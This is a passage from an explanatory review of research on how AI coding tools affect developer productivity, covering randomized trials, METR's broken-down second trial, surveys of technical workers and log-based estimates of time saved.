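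The 26% figure applies to developers who used Copilot because they received access, and many who received access ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers given access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company opened Copilot to everyone in April because developers in the comparison group were asking for it.

Cui and colleagues estimated the effect on users by assuming that access changed output only for developers who used Copilot. They could then attribute the whole difference in output between the two groups to the additional users in the group with access. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, access increased completed pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, and the corresponding estimate for users was 22%. These figures imply that access raised the average share of developers using Copilot by about 18 percentage points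 over the period. The main estimate uses the same logic but gives more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

This method scales up the noise along with the effect. Across Microsoft and Accenture, the estimated effect of access alone was a 4.66% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of 3.56 points, so the true effect might have been zero. The researchers also compared changes in output between developers who adopted Copilot and those who hadn't yet, without relying on the random assignment, and found an increase of only 6.2%. They trusted the randomized estimate more because it avoids selection effects. Still, a true effect of around 10% would fit both results.

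Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. There were no records of who had used Copilot, so the researchers made conservative assumptions about usage. They estimated 39% fewer pull requests among users, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request increased by about 10%. At Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) fell by 17%. The number of builds there almost doubled, so developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running the code to see whether it worked.

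According to MIT Sloan, co-author Mert Demirer emphasized that the companies designed and ran the trials, while he and his colleagues analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, and an MIT initiative funded two others. Peng (2024) entered the study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, in a public registry in October 2024, after the trials had ended, so the registration is not evidence that the researchers chose their outcomes and methods before seeing the data.

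### Effects on later work

A developer might save time today by leaving code that is harder for someone else to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase without AI.

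The second group took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as other code, and the results were similar in quality. Borg and colleagues concluded that any benefit from the earlier AI use was at most small and very uncertain. Some evidence suggested slightly better code when the original developer used AI habitually. The researchers measured quality partly by test coverage and partly by an automated score that penalizes more than 25 kinds of problematic code. The score is a product of CodeScene, the lead author's employer, but the completion times don't depend on it and led to the same conclusion.

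The trial covered one change to each program, so it couldn't detect problems that build up over years. The researchers named two such risks for future study: assistants might lead people to write too much code, and developers might gradually lose their understanding of it. They also noted that their data mostly predate coding agents.

In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, and the estimated saving was 55.9% for habitual AI users. But they call these results observational. Only the second phase was a randomized trial, so the first-phase speedup might partly reflect differences between the people who used AI and those who didn't.

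Shen and Tamkin tested what participants had learned by giving everyone a quiz on the Trio library, without AI, after the exercises. The people who had used AI for the exercises scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). This is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The researchers suggested that people without AI had learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

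How much learning suffered seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz and finished in 22 minutes, while the four who delegated everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so more curious or capable people may have asked better questions. A quiz taken straight after an hour's work also can't show whether the gap would last. If it did, a company that measured only completion times would miss a problem that appears later, when its staff have to correct AI-written code.

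People with AI rated the exercises as easier, even though they weren't significantly faster. This fits the conjecture that developers mistake reduced effort for saved time, but Shen and Tamkin don't report asking participants how much time they thought they had saved.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Work | Effect of AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | New web server | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
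| Cui and colleagues | Developers' own work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Set change to unfamiliar files | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
| Shen and Tamkin | Exercises with an unfamiliar library | 8% less time | 27% less to 11% more |

Chance could explain much of the difference between the last two trials, but it probably doesn't explain their contrast with METR's finding that tasks took 19% longer. Taken at face value, the published intervals put METR's result and Google's adjusted estimate about 2.6 standard errors apart. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times.

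The results probably differ because of the work, the people or the way researchers measured the outcome. Better tools can't explain the pattern, since the oldest tool produced the largest speedup and METR's developers were slower with the much stronger models of 2025.

The set tasks were short and ended when the program passed its tests. METR's developers also had to satisfy demanding reviewers on mature projects. AI plausibly helps less when the standard for finished work is partly unwritten. But Microsoft's developers were also doing their own work, and they completed more of it with Copilot, so switching from set tasks to real ones isn't enough to turn a speedup into a slowdown. None of these trials randomly assigned people to set or real tasks, so their data can't separate the effect of task type from the effects of other factors.

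Counting pull requests instead of measuring time could explain part of the contrast between Microsoft and METR. The 26% increase is close to Google's result, where 21% less time is 1.27 times the speed, but Google's figure is for a single coding task, while pull requests per week depend on everything a developer does. On *EngThrive*'s figures, writing code instantly would by itself raise pull requests by only 18%. For a 26% rise, Copilot would also have to save time elsewhere, or developers would have to spend more of the week coding or submit smaller pull requests. The interval is wide enough that the true increase could also be below 18%.

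Code counts and completion times can move in opposite directions, as they may have in METR's trial. Cui and colleagues didn't have completion times for individual tasks, so nobody can check whether this happened at Microsoft. They argue that the typical scope of a pull request probably stays fairly stable within a company. That seems reasonable for a trial of a few months with an autocomplete tool, but commits rose by only 14%, which was not statistically significant.

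Familiarity with the code is a more promising explanation for METR's slowdown. The web server was new to everyone, and the Google engineers had never seen their files. METR's developers knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. In the Trio exercises, AI didn't produce a large gain even though the material was unfamiliar, but the participants had instructions and examples that covered what they needed. A direct test would give the same tasks, with and without AI, to a project's maintainers and to equally skilled newcomers.

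General experience is easier to examine because most of the trials included both junior and senior people. Peng and colleagues found larger time savings for less experienced programmers, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). At Microsoft, Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Having access to Copilot did benefit junior developers more by a statistically clear margin, but that difference also reflects their greater likelihood of adopting it.

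In the Google trial, by contrast, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.71). Together, the trials moderately support the idea that simple completion tools helped novices more, but they don't show that expertise in general makes AI a hindrance. The expertise that mattered in METR's trial may have been knowledge of a particular codebase, which a senior engineer lacks when starting on unfamiliar files.

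The trials are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show how much funding affects the results. A company that sells a coding tool has an interest in finding a speedup, and the largest effect came from a trial by Copilot's makers. But Anthropic, which also sells coding tools, published a trial in which AI produced no significant speedup and reduced learning.

A trial can also underestimate AI's effect if people in the comparison group secretly use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. The researchers made the rule stricter for a second pilot, but about 25% still broke it. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings confirmed that participants followed the rule.

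## METR's second trial and the loss of its comparison group

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out how AI's effect on developers was changing as the tools improved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data did not reliably show how much AI now helps.

The second trial was larger than the first, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer or less mature ones. METR kept the same procedure but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

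| | Returning developers | New developers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 47 |
| Change in completion time with AI | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |
| Equivalent speed | 1.22 times | 1.04 times |
| Interval as speed | 0.92 to 1.61 times | 0.92 to 1.18 times |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The new developers' estimated time saving was smaller, but the two estimates are only about one standard error apart, so the difference could easily be chance. The smaller saving is still a little surprising, since one might expect AI to help more on smaller and newer projects.

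Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a new finding. In the February post, METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more than in early 2025, but it based this on conversations with participants and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes its work from December to February, is more confident and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The February post's more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

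### How the comparison broke down

During 2025, more open-source developers took up coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR had trouble recruiting for the trial because a growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. The trial therefore lacked data on the people who expected the most from AI. The lower pay probably also made recruitment harder, but METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

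Developers who joined could still keep tasks out of the trial, because they chose which ones to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

An invented example shows how this lowers the measured effect. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight take 90 minutes and two take 20, so all ten take 760 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI helps most, even a perfect trial of the remaining eight would measure a saving of only 10%. Randomization can't fix this because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

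Withholding tasks makes the measured saving too low only if developers know where AI helps. If the same developer guessed wrong and withheld two of the other eight tasks, the trial would find a saving of 27.5%, which is slightly too high. In METR's first trial, developers had some sense of which tasks AI suited, so it's reasonable to assume that AI would have helped more with the withheld tasks than with the submitted ones.

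Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one developer finished none of them. In the first trial, developers had left about as many tasks unfinished with AI allowed as without it. If developers abandon no-AI tasks that turn out to be slow, the no-AI tasks they finish will be unusually quick, and AI will look less useful than it is. METR's regression adjusts for how long developers expected a task to take, but it can't adjust for difficulties they discovered only after starting.

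Even for finished tasks, the recorded times became hard to interpret. Developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some told METR they had difficulty reporting the time they had spent on each task. Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer starts agents on three tasks at once, moves between them and finishes all three 90 minutes later. If each task would have taken an hour without AI, each took 50% longer with AI when measured from start to finish. But the developer did three hours' worth of work in 90 minutes, so AI doubled their speed.

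Recording only active time would solve this problem if people could do it accurately. In the example, they would have to divide the 90 minutes between three tasks and decide which task should include the time lost to switching. They would make AI look too slow if they counted waiting time, and too fast if they left out switching time. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but it will presumably grow as people run more agents at once.

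Some participants said that the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or number of tests. Others said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, so the time saved may differ from the gain in value.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers, because both the missing people and the missing tasks would tend to hide large benefits. The estimates also have random error, which this judgment doesn't address. They could also be biased upward, for example if developers who resent having to work by hand, or who are out of practice, are slower on the no-AI tasks than they would once have been. If the participants' accounts are accurate, though, the biases that hide AI's benefits are probably larger.

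### What the data can still show

METR published the data, and a blogger, TFD (2026), used them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to analyse how much AI's effect varied across tasks and developers. Using a regression like METR's, TFD estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. In a model that let AI's effect differ between developers, the largest estimated speedup for any one person was 25%.

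The difference between tasks weakly supports METR's explanation. Withholding tasks matters more if AI helps some of them much more than others. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds gave larger differences, and didn't calculate how uncertain the estimates were. The gap of seven percentage points could easily be noise, since the intervals for the main results are more than 20 points wide.

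TFD then made a rough attempt to account for the missing data. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had a speedup seven points higher than the rest, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the highest estimate. Averaging the observed and missing groups gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, and warned that the method can't truly correct for selection because nobody has data on what is missing.

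This calculation shows what the result would be if the missing work resembled the most AI-friendly work in the sample. It can't set an upper limit on the saving, because the missing work may be unlike anything the developers submitted. Estimates of the overall saving depend heavily on assumptions about that work. Take the observed saving as 6%, and suppose developers withheld tasks that would have filled a twentieth of their time without AI. If AI halves the time for those tasks, the overall saving is about 8%. If they would have filled a fifth of the time and AI makes them ten times as fast, as with the two-hour task, the overall saving is about 23%. The trial data can't establish which assumption is closer to the truth.

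The returning developers seem to offer a better comparison because METR had tested them before. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, their 18% saving is about 2.3 standard errors from the first trial's 19% slowdown. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty, which is some evidence of a real change. But only ten of the original sixteen developers took part in the second trial, they worked on different tasks, and they may not be typical of the original group.

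Results can also differ between trials even when the tools stay the same. A reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that AI's average effect varies between populations as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI had not improved. This range is probably too wide for the returning developers, who took part in both trials, but it is a good reason not to read the 47 newcomers' result as a measure of how much AI had improved.

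### Does refusing to work without AI prove a large benefit?

Many people will find the refusals more persuasive than the estimates. If experienced developers turn down $50 an hour because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, AI is presumably worth a lot to them.

Someone who refuses expects to lose more by working without AI than the pay is worth to them, but such expectations can be wrong, as they were in the first trial. METR's Nate Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study didn't fully explain why developers misjudged their speed, and that he hoped future work would examine how expectations affect how they use the tools. Most of those developers kept using Cursor afterwards, so people can evidently become attached to AI even where it slows the average task.

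Developers may be reluctant to work without AI for reasons other than lost time. One of the original developers hesitated to join the second trial, telling METR, "I really like using AI!" Another participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is faster and takes less effort than walking, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more to the participant.

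Developers may also have come to depend on agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of students, found that coding agents let participants finish tasks without understanding the code. A developer who doesn't understand code that an agent wrote last month will be slow to change it by hand, and has good reason to refuse to do so. A trial would correctly find that AI saves this developer time today, but some of the saving would come from a problem that AI had created. The result would therefore overstate how much better off the developer is than if they had never used an agent.

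The refusals are still some evidence of a speedup. Nobody objected to working without AI during recruitment for the first trial, and agents became much more capable before the second. The developer who described a choice between two hours with AI and twenty without it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AI to make no difference. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by a factor of about 1.5. If this developer overestimated the speedup by the same factor, AI would still make the task more than six times as fast. Large savings on some tasks are therefore quite believable, but this is little evidence of how common such tasks are.

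METR cut the pay at the same time as the tools changed, so nobody can tell how many of the developers who refused would have accepted $150. At least ten of the original sixteen took part again for a third of the pay, and METR thinks the selection effects involve a minority of developers and tasks. Bowley therefore overstates the case in writing that developers now won't work without AI.

### Other designs and their costs

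METR's February post listed several ways to continue. The one closest to the original trial is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, in which people would be more likely to follow the rules. If tasks averaged two hours, as they did in the first trial, 800 of them would cost $80,000 in pay at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. A short trial would miss effects that take months to appear, such as the loss of understanding.

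Researchers could instead set the tasks themselves, so that nobody could withhold the ones AI helps most. People could still refuse to sign up, and the result might not apply to ordinary work, a criticism that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* makes of earlier studies with assigned tasks. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), experiments where developers bring their own work are more realistic but tend to be small, like METR's first trial.

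To avoid needing people who are willing to work without AI, *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long each of about 50 set tasks would take an unaided person, then paying engineers to do them with each new model. At about an hour per task, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as AI research. Repeating the tasks could show whether newer models save more time than older ones. But the measured speedup over unaided work would be only as accurate as the estimates of unaided time, and METR's first trial gives little reason to trust such estimates.

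METR has since tried another way to keep a comparison group. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, everyone used AI, but METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

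This design solves several of the earlier problems. Participants don't have to give up AI, and they can't choose easier tasks. Because everyone works on a single task for the same number of hours, there is no need to divide time between parallel jobs. The design also shows that a practical controlled experiment is still possible, at least for comparing models, despite Bowley's doubts.

The result doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Researchers could in principle compare each model with an older one and multiply the speedups, but one comparison would still have to be with people working without AI. The pilot also covered only one task, with a clear numerical goal that may suit AI unusually well. And if progress on the script slows after the first few hours, a small improvement in the final result can correspond to a large saving in time. METR published the pilot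 as a research note, which goes through less review than its main reports, and by early December 2026 it had apparently not released a new trial that compared AI with no AI.

If people were randomized instead of tasks, participants would withhold fewer tasks, but more people would refuse to take part and the results would be less precise. If some people left after learning that they couldn't use AI, that would distort the comparison further.

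METR also plans to keep testing what agents can do alone. These evaluations need no human comparison group once researchers know how long the tasks take people, but they don't directly measure how much an agent helps a person. They also go out of date. The *Progress Report* says that even METR's expanded set of tasks is nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

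Researchers can observe ordinary AI-assisted work without asking anyone to give up AI, and there is plenty of it. In its February post, METR put Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub at about 4%. But it is hard to work out what would have happened without AI. In an analysis of engineering work on Codex, the research institute Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It considers the resulting speedup an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

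Access to a company's internal records can help outside researchers, but the company may then control what they can publish. Anthropic gave METR research data and access to staff for interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Excerpts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that METR had about 15 interviews and the results of internal surveys, in which staff reported dramatic gains that METR found "challenging to interpret".

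Questionnaires are the cheapest alternative, and people who refuse to work without AI can still answer them. Self-reports involve guesswork, but METR thought that careful questions, combined with records of how people spend their time, could produce useful evidence. It surveyed technical workers in 2026.

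## What technical workers reported in 2026 and what their logs suggest

METR ran a survey from February to April 2026 and published the answers of 349 people in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

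### Who answered and what METR asked

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, programming with AI for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR recruited the survey's participants from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, its own staff and their professional contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was far higher among staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Payment may have attracted some people with no strong opinions about AI, but how the other 98% would have answered is unknown. METR acknowledged that people who finish such a survey may have thought a lot about the topic or have unusual views on AI use.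 The medians therefore describe this group better than they describe technical workers in general.

For speed, METR asked how much AI changed the time people's tasks took. The answers are probably closest to uplift on new tasks.

METR asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should say they would have produced half the value, but METR found that answers to the months and fraction questions didn't match well. It had also expected higher answers about copies, because dividing work between people is inefficient, but didn't clearly find them. The same people answered all three questions, so much of the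 difference between a 40% gain and a doubling presumably comes from the phrasing.

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

People reported larger gains in speed than in value, as the theory of uplift predicts. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because it had expected many cases like the academic's website.

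### What the checks can establish

METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. METR gave respondents points for each sign of unreliable answers, such as claiming more years with coding agents than with AI tools of any kind, or reporting shares of working hours that added up to far more than 100%. About a third of respondents had no such signs, and METR removed 10 of the original 359 for unreliable answers. Most of the main results didn't depend on how strict the filter was, though the median for speed could change.

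These comparisons can identify people who misread the questions or answered carelessly, but a consistent answer may still be false. Some respondents may have kept their answers consistent because they expected METR to check.

Survey respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, which METR noted roughly agrees with the 32% speedup that developers in its first trial expected at about that time. This suggests that the respondents had similar beliefs to those developers, who turned out to be wrong. If the respondents overestimated the value of AI by the same factor of about 1.5, the true figure for March 2026 would be between 0.93 and 1.33 times. The error may well have changed since then, but one of this size would leave it unclear whether AI helped at all.

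Surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments. METR warned that the gap doesn't show how much survey respondents exaggerate, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when AI tools were much better.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to move towards tasks that AI does well. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation. The comparison is some evidence that people's estimates depend on what they have read about AI and productivity, but it doesn't show which estimates are right. Respondents who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains, which could reflect either a real benefit or greater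 enthusiasm.

METR then examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that the enormously more valuable work wasn't public. Two others described feats that METR doubted AI agents could perform. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value. METR didn't have enough information to judge the remaining two.

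Only this check compared answers with actual work, and the answers matched the work poorly for the two people METR could check. But it is little evidence about the median, which would be the same if those seven people had claimed a threefold gain. METR thought averages as high as those it found were plausible, but that people might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

Finally, METR asked how much money people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer came to 29% of that month's salary. This is some evidence that people value the tools, and METR saw it as broadly consistent with the reported gains, but considered it weak. METR didn't know the salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location, and some answers exceeded the person's entire estimated salary. The question was also hypothetical, and employees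 have little reason to pay for gains that mostly go to their employers. METR suggested that a future study could take away some participants' AI access for a month and ask employers what they would pay.

A more recent survey shows that self-reported gains are not always large and growing. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. A developer who does 50 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week would meet that threshold while working only 1.25 times as fast as normal. About three quarters of Atlassian's respondents therefore claimed less than this, while METR's median respondent claimed to be three times as fast. People who use the time to do more work may not regard it as saved, which could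 explain part of the difference. The two surveys also asked different people.

METR recommended that AI companies ask their staff about value instead of speed, and that they also survey managers or productivity researchers, whose answers might be better grounded. In informal polls at Anthropic in autumn 2026, staff reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such polls are much cruder than the surveys METR recommended, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

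### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Logs of work with coding agents avoid some of these problems because they record what people asked for, what the agent produced and when. METR's Amy Deng tested them as a cheaper alternative to trials in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026). METR had 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor:

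time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ human time spent with AI

She estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. If someone typed messages at 9:02, 9:06 and 9:31, the total would be 20 minutes. A window counts only once even if the person was working with several agents, so the method handles parallel work better than METR's trials did. It doesn't count time that someone spends reading or testing the agent's work without typing, which makes AI look more useful than it is. It also counts a full ten minutes for a message that took a few seconds, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

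The time the work would have taken without AI is harder to determine, and Deng used language models to estimate it. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, keeping the changes to the code, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful parts. Deng told GPT-5 to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that such an engineer wouldn't have introduced.

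The estimates for the seven people ranged from about 2 to 12, or from about 1.5 to 13 including uncertainty from day-to-day variation.

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average number of agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.62 | 2.74 | 11.32 |
| B | 6.34 | 1.57 | 4.05 |
| C | 5.08 | 1.48 | 3.87 |
| D | 3.90 | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| E | 3.33 | 1.29 | 2.99 |
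| F | 3.15 | 1.38 | 3.19 |
| G | 2.11 | 1.07 | 1.26 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans that let agents work alone for one to three hours or more. Deng thought METR's first trial might have understated AI's potential because developers worked on one task at a time. But with only seven people, one of them very different from the rest, it's hard to tell whether running more agents caused the higher savings.

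Person A's figures also show why the factor should not be read as a gain in output. Multiplying the averages gives about 130 hours of unaided work per day, or about 3,400 hours over the 26 days that A was active, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work in one month. In the session with A's highest factor, 196, A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes. The estimate may be right, but few people would spend 13 hours on such a comparison by hand.

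### How accurate are the estimates?

Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

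Deng noted that this is higher than the 0.67 correlation for software developers in an earlier Anthropic test. But those developers were predicting how long tasks actually took, while GPT-5's estimates were only compared with people's guesses about work that nobody had done without AI. METR's first trial found that developers were bad at this kind of guess. The validation therefore shows that GPT-5's estimates match people's fairly well, but not that either are accurate.

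Deng also checked the estimates against the amount of code one person committed each day, which explained about 46% of the daily variation in the estimates. This is weak support, since the model had access to the code when it made its estimates. She concluded that the method could distinguish time savings of 1, 10 and 100 times, but individual figures were only approximate.

In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was higher than the human one. The model tended to count an agent's work as successful if the user left without complaining, and it assessed each session separately, so it could include work the user later undid or had to repeat. It also estimated the time for a generic experienced engineer, and METR's staff are probably faster than that at their own specialities.

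Over a few days, Deng then asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All of their answers were lower than her estimates from the logs, and most were below the 90% confidence intervals. Using logs therefore may not correct for exaggerated self-reports. But METR staff had also reported unusually low gains in the survey, so a comparison at another company might give a different result. Without measured times for the same work done by hand, there is no way to know how much of the gap comes from the model's overestimates and how much from staff being too cautious.

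### Why the result is a soft upper limit

Even a perfectly accurate time savings factor would probably exceed the gain in value, because of task substitution. Of eight pull requests that one person had assessed, about three and a half were work that METR's staff member wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Suppose a person has a time savings factor of 4, and half of the unaided time is for such extra work. The gain in value would be a factor of 2 if the extra work is worthless, and between 2 and 4 if it has some value.

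The factor also covers only the time spent with Claude Code, and people are more likely to use it where they expect it to help. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the coding would have taken four times as long without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall factor is 2.5.

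The 2.5-times figure is the uplift on new tasks. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight (one hour of coding and four of other work), an uplift of 1.6 times. Under the square-root rule from METR's example of documents and pull requests, the day's value would double. Someone could therefore describe the same researcher as 1.6, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as productive without any measurement error.

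Deng calls the limit soft because the true gain could exceed it. A person might save even more time using AI for something other than coding, though she thought this unlikely for these seven people. AI might also let people do more valuable work than they could before, which a comparison of times would miss. She thought the true gain was probably positive but much smaller than the factors. She proposed comparing the method with a randomized trial to see how closely the two agree and whether logs could predict a trial's result.

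### Pull requests on OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to study public work at a company that builds frontier models. It collected 7,524 pull requests merged into the public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then divided those hours between the days the contributor had worked on the change.

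The results show how often someone produced, in one day, changes that would have taken an unaided engineer a long time:

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more | 90% interval for 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% to 5.8% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
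| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% to 6.5% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8% to 9.9% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have contributed a lot on those days. The increase in 2026 is too large to be sampling noise in the individual days, although the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they treat the same person's days as independent. On three quarters of the days in the latest period, the estimate was below 12 hours. Those days could also have involved a large speedup, since engineers do more than merge code, but the data don't show it.

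Epoch AI didn't know how long the contributors had worked, so it couldn't calculate a time savings factor. It inferred working days from commit timestamps, so a contributor who worked for a week and committed it all on Friday would appear to have done a week's work that day.

The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the median pull request, the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half of the middle estimates, a day's output estimated at 24 hours of unaided work would represent only 12, which a determined engineer could manage in a day. A constant error of this kind would not explain the upward trend, but a growing one might, for instance if agents increasingly write longer or more elaborate code than a person would have written to solve the same problem. Epoch AI told the models to judge changes by difficulty and not just by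 size, but the models still had to estimate the time needed to reproduce the exact change.

Epoch AI tested 20 pull requests with more reasoning effort and with access to the full code changes, and the estimates hardly changed. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test can't detect a mistake that all the models share. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't rule out such a mistake either, because GPT-5 had read transcripts of the work, while Epoch AI's models saw only the finished changes and their descriptions.

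### Anthropic's estimate from 100,000 conversations

The time savings factor came from a broader analysis that Anthropic published in November 2025. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, on tasks ranging from programming to food preparation. Claude estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI reduced that by an estimated 80%, a factor of five.

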